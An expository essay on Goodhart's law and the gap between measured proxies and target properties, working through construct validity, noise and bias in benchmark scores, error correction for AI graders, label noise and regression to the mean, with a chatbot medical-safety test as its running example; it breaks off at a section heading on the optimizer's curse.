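# Goodhart's law and the gap between a test and the property it stands for

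## What it means for a test to stand in for a property

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it to steer or reward something. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to school examinations, crime statistics, hospital targets and tests of artificial intelligence. A more basic difficulty is that evaluators usually care about something they cannot observe directly, such as learning or safety, so they score something they can observe. The two may differ even when nobody is trying to raise the score.

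### From a property to a score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice. Staff write 500 medical questions and put them to the chatbot, and doctors mark each reply safe or unsafe. The doctors mark 450 replies safe, so the chatbot scores 90%. AI researchers would call this test a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. If the developer later trains a second program to mark replies as the doctors did, each of the doctors' marks becomes a label, meaning the recorded outcome that a program learns to predict or is graded against.

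The property is safe medical advice. To test for it, the developer first has to define it, and counts a reply as safe if following it would cause no serious harm. This definition leaves out lesser harms, so a reply that frightens a healthy person into spending a night in an emergency department counts as safe. The staff who wrote the 500 questions know which symptoms matter and fit each question in one message, whereas real users may forget to mention that they are pregnant, or mention it only in the fourth message. The scoring rule gives one point per safe reply, so a reply that could kill someone is scored the same as one that could put them in hospital for a day. The final score is an average over all the questions, so it would be 90% whether the 50 failures were scattered across medicine or all concerned infants.

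Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, a framework for judging AI evaluations, use a similar medical case to separate three activities that people tend to confuse. Counting the harmful replies is measurement. Using the count to judge how safe the system is in a clinical setting is evaluation. Saying that the system is ready for patients is a claim, and a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the count. "This chatbot answers tidy one-message questions safely about nine times in ten" needs little evidence beyond the test, while "This chatbot is safe for patients" needs much more. A test that cannot support the broad claim may still support the narrow one, which is a reason to restate what a weak test shows before discarding it.

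Some notation makes the differences easier to keep apart. Write G for the property (also called the goal or the construct) and M for the proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for it. The discrepancy ξ is the proxy minus the property, so that

M = G + ξ.

Suppose the chatbot would safely answer 84% of the medical questions its users will ask next year. Then G is 84, M is 90 and ξ is +6 points. In practice nobody knows G, which is why a test is needed.

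Part of ξ is noise, which averages out over repeated measurements. With 500 fresh questions of the same sort, the score might be 88.4% or 91.2%. The other part is bias, which remains however often the test is repeated. If tidy questions are easier than real ones, a test with 50,000 tidy questions will inflate the chatbot's score as much as a test with 500. Bias distorts comparisons most when it differs between the things compared. Error whose size or direction depends on the group or system under test is called differential error. For example, a chatbot that writes in the measured tone doctors like may gain eight points from the marking while a blunter rival gains two, and the ranking can then be wrong even though the doctors marked both by the same rule.

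Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. A reliable test of chatbot safety gives nearly the same ranking each time it is run, but it can do this even if it is actually ranking the chatbots by tone of voice. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended property, in this case safety.

### Leaving something out and letting something in

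The term "construct validity" comes from psychology. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained construct validity, the committee's chief innovation, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Until then, testers had usually validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome they already accepted. That works when only the outcome matters. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block puzzle needs to know only whether the score predicts something the employer cares about.

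Checking a test against a criterion fails when the criterion is itself doubtful. Personnel psychologists call this the criterion problem. To check a hiring test, a firm needs a record of who turned out to be good at the job, but it has only supervisors' ratings or sales figures, which are proxies too. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that counts dots in a patient's copy of a drawing as a sign of "compulsive rigidity", with a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. When asked why one easy-going patient was rated rigid, the psychiatrist says it was partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters, and if the two measures correlate, it is sensible to conclude that they share something. Doctors' marks for the chatbot's replies are a doubtful criterion in the same way.

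A proxy can leave out part of the property it stands for, as the 500 questions leave out conversations that run over several messages, or it can pick up something else, as the marking picks up tone. The psychologist Samuel Messick named these faults construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a test captures all components of the construct, and whether it captures only those. Cronbach and Meehl had already found the second fault in existing tests. Scores on one test of how well students interpret data depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about.

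They also showed how to set rough limits on how much of a test reflects the property it stands for. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity test is irrelevant to creativity. Suppose the same test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity. That suggests that at least 36% of the variance reflects creativity, which puts the share between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative, since the test and the laboratory problem may share something unrelated to creativity. Evidence about whether a test is valid usually supports a range like this rather than a yes or a no.

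When there is no trustworthy criterion to compare a test with, Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking it against a web of predictions, which they called a nomological network. If a questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, high scorers should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, their friends should rate them as tense, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. Scores should also not correlate with what a rival interpretation predicts, such as career ambitions if the questionnaire measured academic aspiration instead. Each successful prediction adds some support to the claim that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, and repeated failures refute it. The method is laborious. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow it, so nobody knows the construct validity of many popular psychological measures.

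*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a rival account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this account, correlations with other attributes do not establish validity, and validation should study how the attribute produces the score. Their companion paper, *Validity and Truth*, calls a test valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute. The official position in educational and psychological testing is closer to Messick's, in which validity belongs to an interpretation or use of the scores and comes in degrees.

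The causal account identifies a real weakness in relying on networks of correlations. More capable chatbots may do better on the 500 questions, other safety tests and medical licensing exams, so the scores would all correlate positively even if the 500 questions measured only general ability. But the account also requires safety to be a single quantity inside the chatbot that produces the doctors' marks, and it is far from clear that such a quantity exists. "Safe" may only summarise thousands of separate behaviours, in which case, on a strict reading, no test of safety is valid. The equation M = G + ξ is slightly closer to the view of Borsboom and colleagues, since it treats G as a quantity that has a value. For the chatbot, this is harmless as long as G means a definite rate, the share of real questions it would answer safely. The two camps are also closer in practice than they sound, since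 Cronbach and Meehl also considered how people arrive at their scores. They recommended watching people take a test, and noted that a low score on a mathematics test means something different if many errors come from misreading the questions.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

A test can have all of these faults even when nobody is trying to beat it. Goodhart was concerned with numbers that governments had begun to rely on. In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984, a reprint of his 1975 paper) called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Economists at the Bank of England had been fitting equations for the public's demand for money, and one of these economists had judged the equations accurate enough to be useful in guiding policy. Hacche's *The demand for money in the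 United Kingdom* re-examined those findings in light of more recent experience.

Goodhart recounts the origin of his law in *Goodhart's law* (2018). Central banks could not control inflation directly, so each chose a monetary aggregate (a particular way of adding up the money in the economy) as an intermediate target. Each picked the aggregate that had until then shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explained some of it, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant it as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

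The main support for the remark is that the targeted aggregates deteriorated more than the untargeted ones, although the oil shock hit both. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the banks chose the aggregates with the best records, and any best record is partly luck. Those aggregates would probably have deteriorated more than the others even without pressure from the banks.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, had a similar idea. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) he proposed what he called pessimistic laws. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved.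 Departments under pressure to raise it could leave complaints unrecorded, which makes the rate inaccurate. They could also undermine justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed. Campbell's account includes this harm to the thing measured, while Goodhart's sentence covers only the loss of the statistical relationship.

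Most people quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on the spread of auditing in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin had said nearly the same in a book chapter the year before. Strathern had examinations in mind, and her next sentence, which Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reproduces, makes the narrower point that the more a good result is expected, the less useful the examination is for telling candidates apart.

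Whether Campbell or Goodhart came first depends on what counts. Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart presented his in Sydney, but it appeared in print only in December 1976. Jeffery Rodamar, of the US Department of Education, argued in 2018 for Campbell's priority because versions of his statement go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), agree that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". The dates favour Campbell, but the two laws differ enough that stating his own law first does not quite mean he stated Goodhart's first.

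### The gap at rest and the gap under pressure

Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators of learning when teachers are aiming at general competence, but that they lose that value when the scores become the goal of the teaching. The test paper can be identical in both cases, so a study that validated it under ordinary teaching is weak evidence of what it measures once a school's budget depends on it. The same distinction applies to every kind of proxy.

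The proxy gap covers every way in which a proxy fails to match its property, whether or not anyone is trying to raise the proxy. The chatbot test has a gap before any developer has seen it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly people select candidates, or change behaviour, to raise the proxy. Alison Wolf, in a talk on educational assessment, drew a contrast with engineering: "People, unlike beams, do not simply lie there when they are being measured." A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation pressure weakens the link between proxy and property. Proxy failure is a worse case, in which raising the proxy further makes the property worse.

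Pressure does not always open a gap. Unintended Consequences reports an objection by the writer Noah Smith that Goodhart's original sentence, taken as a general claim, is plainly false. Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease. Governments have pushed hand-washing for exactly that reason, through laws for kitchen workers and lessons in schools, and the correlation still holds. The example is a good one, and it suggests when to expect trouble. Washing hands prevents disease, so anyone who really raises the one lowers the other. If inspectors began to reward restaurants for the number of washes entered in a logbook, the entries would probably part from the washing fairly soon. (Goodhart did write "tend to".)

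### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

"Pressure" covers several mechanisms that need different remedies. Scott Garrabrant sorted them into four in a 2017 blog post, which he and David Manheim expanded the following year. They describe a regulator who has a goal but can act only on a proxy for it.

A regressional effect arises because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. If the developer tests forty versions of the chatbot and releases the top scorer, some of its lead is probably noise, and its G will on average fall short of its M. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental kind of Goodhart effect and say that no inexact measure can avoid it.

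In an extremal effect, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the property no longer holds. Among ordinary chatbots, those that more often tell people to see a doctor may well be safer. But a chatbot at the top of the scale may say it to everyone, even someone asking how long to keep a plaster on, and users soon learn to ignore the advice. The relationship may fail because someone fitted a formula to a narrow range of cases, or because the instrument becomes inaccurate, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The world may also change past some threshold, as when wind speed varies differently with height above the atmospheric boundary layer, the layer of air nearest the ground.

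Causal effects require someone to intervene, while regressional and extremal effects require only selection. In the causal case, the regulator changes the score without acting through the property. A teacher who alters grades raises M without changing what students learned. A developer who adds "be careful, this is a medical question" to each of the 500 test items also raises M without improving the answers users get, since users will not type that. Causal effects can occur even when the regulator understands the system. A company with a perfect model of the wind can still make the model's predictions wrong by building enough windmills to slow the wind down.

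An adversarial effect involves a second party with goals of its own. For example, a supplier who wants the contract obtains the test questions and trains the chatbot on them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, the party already had its own aims and exploits the regulator's measure. In the second, the regulator changed the party's aims by offering a reward. The standard example of the second case, which may be a legend, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

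One objection to this taxonomy is that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law at all. Tall people are on average better at basketball, but a coach who picks players by height alone will miss the best player because height is an imperfect guide. It was equally imperfect before the coach used it, so it has not "ceased to be a good measure". On this view, the law should cover only failures that go beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation. The correlation between height and skill does usually drop within a group chosen for height, but that follows from the narrower range of heights, and the coach learns nothing new about height from it.

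The objection is historically right, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed. Goodhart was describing what happens when an authority tries to control something, and a coach who measures players' heights does not change them. The regressional kind still belongs on the list for a practical reason. Because of the selection, the winning version's 90% overstates its safety, and the developer who publishes that figure will be just as wrong as if somebody had cheated.

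The other complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad. It covers a liar, a bounty hunter and an employee who sincerely follows a badly written bonus scheme. It also defines its cases by who acts, while the other categories are defined by how the statistical relationship fails. Manheim and Garrabrant partly answer this with their subdivisions. They also accept that the second party works by producing one of the other effects. The cobra breeders, for example, found a cause of dead cobras that the authorities had overlooked, which is a causal effect produced deliberately. The category is therefore a poor guide to the mechanism, but it still matters when choosing a remedy, because keeping the test questions secret can stop a supplier from training on them but can't prevent lucky scores.

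## How noise and bias enter a score or a label

Psychologists worked out how to handle noise, the random part of the discrepancy ξ, early in the twentieth century. Their model, classical test theory, is one line long:

observed score = true score + error.

The true score is the average a candidate would get over endless repetitions of the same test, and the error is the difference between the score from one sitting and that average. The word "true" is misleading because, in the notation M = G + ξ, the true score is G plus the bias. The chatbot that answers 84% of real questions safely but averages 90% on tidy ones has a true score of 90, and its six-point bias cannot be detected with classical test theory alone.

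### Reliability, and what noise does to correlations

Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores, so it depends on which candidates take the test as well as on the test itself. Suppose a laboratory tests many chatbots whose true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each score. The variances are 16 and 4, so the reliability is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.80. If the laboratory then tests only the leading chatbots, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability drops to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, even though the test and its noise have not changed.

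*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) judges AI graders (language models that mark other systems' output) by the psychologists' convention that a reliability above 0.7 is acceptable, meaning that at least 70% of the variance reflects real differences in quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives a reason to distrust any fixed cut-off. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists, and Zhu knew the right marks because he or she had constructed the answers. A standard coefficient of consistency among checklist items was 0.5223 for the AI's marks and 0.5231 for the error-free marks, so by this coefficient even a flawless grader would miss a cut-off of 0.7. In simulations with the grader's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how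 much the answers differed in quality.

Noise also weakens correlations. Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose a developer compares chatbots' scores on the 500-question test with doctors' reviews of real conversations, and the correlation between the true scores is 0.70. The test has a reliability of 0.80, but the reviews have a reliability of only 0.50 because the doctors read few conversations per chatbot. The developer will see a correlation of about 0.70 × √(0.80 × 0.50) = 0.44. Squaring 0.44 would lead the developer to conclude that the two measures share about a fifth of their variance, although the true scores share about half.

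Dividing 0.44 by √0.40 recovers the 0.70 only if both reliabilities are right and the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same doctors mark both measures and like a calm tone, they may give chatbots with that tone higher scores on both, and the observed correlation can exceed the true one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues shifted AI models' annotations, and warns that systematic errors of this kind can exaggerate or reverse a relationship.

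### Noise in a benchmark score

Take a chatbot that answers 80% of the 500 questions safely. If the questions are a random draw from a much larger pool, the standard error (the typical distance between this score and the score on the whole pool) is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Now suppose a rival scores 82% on 500 other questions from the pool. Both scores are noisy, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. Two equally safe chatbots would differ by 2 points or more roughly two times in five, so the rival's lead proves very little. Each chatbot would have to answer about 3,000 questions before a 2-point lead reached the usual threshold for significance. This agrees with the warning in *evalci* (2026) that such a gap is often within the noise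 even on a few thousand items.

A developer can compare the two chatbots more precisely by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.5 points to 1.8. The rival's lead would still be unconvincing, but the added precision requires no extra testing. The method does require results for individual questions, which developers rarely publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing them should be the norm, partly because many faults in a test don't show up in its average score.

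Miller also shows that the simple formula can greatly understate the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to fail several questions at once, so the questions provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. For one Anthropic model on DROP, the standard error was 0.44 points under the simple formula and 1.34 after accounting for the grouping.

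All of this treats the questions as a sample. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which concerns all questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, which is what most people who read a benchmark score care about. Generalised accuracy still covers only questions like those in the test, so no standard error includes the bias from tidy questions.

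Language models also answer the same question differently on different runs. Miller works through a case in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging six cuts it by five-ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both sources of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, noise between runs usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions, so averaging helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a simple comparison to tell them apart. With shared questions and averaged answers, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

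The wording of the prompt and the choice of grader add more variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI graders judge 141 chatbot responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Repeated calls to the same grader accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a grader, the questions accounted for most of the variance, and four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A developer who repeats every call to a single safety grader is spending money to reduce the smallest source of noise, and a small pilot study would show this.

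Evaluators often check graders by counting how often they agree, but this overstates the graders' reliability when most replies are safe. Two doctors who each mark 90% of replies safe at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two graders, corrects for this by dividing their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the doctors instead agree on 91% of replies, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, which he selected to cover known problems, and found that 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because graders who share a bias can agree on the same wrong labels.

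### Labels and the two ways to get them wrong

A grader that marks each reply as a pass or a failure can miss a real failure or flag an acceptable reply. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The two kinds of error do not usually cancel, and when failures are rare, false alarms outnumber missed failures.

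Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 10,000 replies, 200 are unsafe and the grader flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 safe replies, which is 490. The total is 670, so the chatbot appears to fail 6.7% of the time. The grader is right about 95% of replies, yet the measured failure rate is more than three times the true rate. The grader also hides progress, because halving the true rate to 1% only lowers the measured rate to about 5.9%.

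The arithmetic can run backwards. If π is the true failure rate, the rate the grader reports is

reported rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for π gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85, which is the original 2%.

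The correction is right only if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new replies as on the human-checked replies used to measure them, and if the people who checked those replies were right. The grader must also do better than chance, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. When failures are rare, the developer needs a very precise estimate of the specificity. If the true specificity is 95% but the developer believes it is 96%, the corrected failure rate is 3.1%. If the developer believes it is 94%, the corrected rate is 0.8%, and at 93% it is below zero. Estimating the specificity to within one percentage point either way takes about 1,800 human-checked safe replies.

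### Correcting AI graders in practice

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the Rogan–Gladen correction for AI graders, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's measured error rates. They simulated a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, with 200 human-checked examples for calibration. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The correction brought all six models' estimated win rates closer to the rates from human votes, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank models with similar win rates.

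Anyone with enough human labels to calibrate a grader could also use those labels to estimate the failure rate directly. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for the same number of human labels, the corrected AI grader gives a more precise estimate when the grader is accurate and the true rate is not too far from 50%. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for this, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. For the rare failures in the example above, their formula gives the corrected estimate more than three times the variance of a plain human count, even if the AI grader marks an unlimited number of replies.

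Calibration makes more sense if the developer can measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, and the paper used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The specificity estimate comes from only 94 pairs, three of which the model misjudged, so the correction is unreliable where similar comments are rare.

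The method fails with even fewer labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human-confirmed cases of out-of-catalogue recommendations for one film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI grader flagged no defects in a batch of conversations from a commercial service, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can only rescale what the grader reports, so it could not recover any of the 23.

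Reusing a grader's error rates across different AI models is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. When Mistral Large graded the answers, the raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction based on one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. The grader was barely better than chance at judging Gemma's answers, and much worse than it was on Qwen's. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the AI grader only to refine the estimate, correctly put Gemma ahead but made the gap about three times too large. With a grader this poor, it is sensible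 to get more human labels or drop the comparison.

### Errors that differ between groups

Fiedler's biology case is an example of differential error. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's English replies are unsafe, and so are 20% of its Spanish replies. The grader has a specificity of 95% in both languages, but it catches 90% of the unsafe English replies and only 60% of the unsafe Spanish ones.

| | English | Spanish |
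|---|---|---|
| True rate of unsafe replies | 20% | 20% |
| Rate the grader reports | 22% | 16% |
| Corrected with a pooled sensitivity of 75% | 24.3% | 15.7% |
| Corrected with each language's own sensitivity | 20% | 20% |

The grader creates a 6-point gap where none exists, and it makes the users with the weaker safety check appear safer. The pooled correction widens the gap to almost 9 points because it divides an unequal error by a number smaller than one. An evaluator who looks only at the grader's output cannot tell this situation from one in which the chatbot really is safer in Spanish.

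Differential error can also undermine attempts to make a program fair. A developer might require the program to flag the same share of cases in each group, or to make errors at the same rate in each. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) show in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that when the labels' error rates differ between groups, imposing such a requirement without allowing for the difference can make the program both less accurate and less fair. Developers have trained real systems in medicine and criminal justice on labels with this problem.

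### Learning from wrong labels

Training can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are spread evenly. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied the simplest case in 1988, in which every label has the same probability ρ, below one half, of being flipped, regardless of the example or its true class. They showed that, given enough examples, a learner can still find a good rule by choosing the one that disagrees least often with the noisy labels. In their analysis, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so flipping 30% of labels multiplies it by about six.

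Suppose a reply has an 80% chance of being unsafe, given everything the classifier can observe about it. If each label has a 30% chance of being flipped, the chance that the reply is labelled unsafe is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. For a reply with a 40% chance of being unsafe, it is 46%. Flipping moves every probability towards 50% but never across it. The best classifier calls a reply unsafe when the probability exceeds 50%, so it makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels.

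The same arithmetic applies when people use noisy labels to test a classifier. If 30% of the labels are flipped, a classifier that is really 95% accurate will score 68%, and one that is really 90% accurate will score 66%. The better classifier still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2, so sampling noise can hide it much more easily.

Uneven errors can teach a program to pass replies that are probably unsafe. The Spanish labels miss 40% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. A reply with a 70% chance of being unsafe is therefore labeled "unsafe" only 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 43.5% of the time, and a program trained on these labels will learn to pass it. With unlimited data, the program would reproduce its labels perfectly and still pass every Spanish reply whose chance of being unsafe is below 82%, compared with 53% for English replies.

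Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, prove a general condition under which label errors leave the best classifier unchanged. Error rates may vary from case to case and between the two classes, as long as the difference between the classes is small in close calls. If nearly every reply is obviously safe or obviously dangerous, even the Spanish labels would do little harm. If the error rates are uneven but known, the developer can also move the threshold. Here the program should call a Spanish reply unsafe once the predicted chance of an "unsafe" label passes 32.5%.

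Even when label noise leaves the best possible classifier unchanged, a given method may not find it. Cannings and colleagues simulated a problem in which 90% of cases belonged to one class, and flipped 30% of the training labels. Nearest neighbours and support vector machines still performed fairly well, especially with large samples. Linear discriminant analysis was the best of the three methods with clean labels, but with flipped labels it remained worse than the best possible classifier regardless of the amount of data.

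Moving the threshold requires knowing the error rates, which generally cannot be determined from the noisy labels. Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* that different error rates can fit exactly the same noisy data and imply different best classifiers. The only exception is a problem with two equally common classes, and the noisy labels are not enough to establish whether the classes are equally common.

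### Why more data leaves bias in place

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error but doesn't change the bias, so a large biased test can give a narrow interval around the wrong value. Suppose a test overstates a chatbot's safety by 2 points and gives it a score of around 90%. With 500 questions, the 95% interval contains the true rate about two times in three. With 50,000 questions, it almost never does. Messing also found, in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, that intervals that ignored the choice of grader and prompt contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

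Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends on what the evaluator repeats. If one grader marks everything, that grader's strictness is a bias, and marking more replies doesn't reduce it. If the evaluator averages scores from many graders, each one's strictness becomes noise and mostly cancels out. Averaging doesn't remove faults that the graders share or faults in the questions, such as a coding problem whose test rejects correct programs on every run.

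Detecting bias takes evidence from outside the measurement. Changing the suspected source, for instance by bringing in a second grader or rewording the instructions, can reveal a problem, but a disagreement between two graders does not show which of them is too strict. To find out, the evaluator needs a reference more trustworthy than the test, with enough cases to estimate errors separately for each group or system. In Zhu's study, the known correct marks showed that the AI grader accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected only 0.1% of those present, which no reliability coefficient could have shown.

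*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measures such bias by comparing AI graders' marks with human marks. Twelve AI graders each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their marks all correlated with the human marks to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient grader averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below. Repeating the marking made each grader's scores more consistent but did not make them accurate. Replacing one version of Claude Sonnet with the next lowered the average mark by 133 points, which a school could have mistaken for a sharp decline in its pupils' writing.

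Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to estimate each grader's average error and subtracted it from that grader's scores. Before this adjustment, 56% of all essays had a passing human mark but were failed by one harsh grader. The adjustment reduced that share to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, because a single adjustment cannot correct disagreements about particular essays. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of marks for each essay and no record of who gave it. If those markers were too generous, the adjusted AI graders would be too generous as well.

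## What happens when the highest scorer is chosen

Because of the regressional effect, a developer who tests forty versions of a chatbot and releases the top scorer will on average overestimate its safety, even if the test has no bias and nobody has tried to beat it.

### Regression to the mean

The size of the overstatement is easy to derive in one standard case. Let the property G and the discrepancy ξ be independent and normally distributed, and measure both from their averages so that each has a mean of zero. The score is M = G + ξ. Write k for Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)), and split the property into two pieces, kM and the remainder G − kM. The covariance between the remainder and M is Var(G) − k × (Var(G) + Var(ξ)), which equals zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. That leaves

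E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

where the left side means the average property of candidates who score m.

If the error is all noise, the fraction is the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.80, chatbots that score 10 points above average are really about 8 points above it. Among the leading chatbots, where the same test had a reliability of 0.20, those that score 4 points above the group's average are really less than 1 point above it. Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean. Francis Galton noticed it in the 1880s in the heights of parents and their children.

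Suppose there are 100 candidates, and the property and the error each have a variance of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.5. The formula halves this, so the winner's expected true value is about 1.8. The best candidate in the pool has a true value of about 2.5 but usually doesn't win.

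| Candidates | Top score | Winner's true value | Best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Choosing by score is still far better than choosing at random, which would give an average of 0, and a larger pool produces a better winner. But half of every increase in the top score is error. The score also predicts the property less well among the top scorers. In a large pool, its correlation with the property is 0.71 overall but only 0.30 among the top 1%.

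### The optimizer's curse

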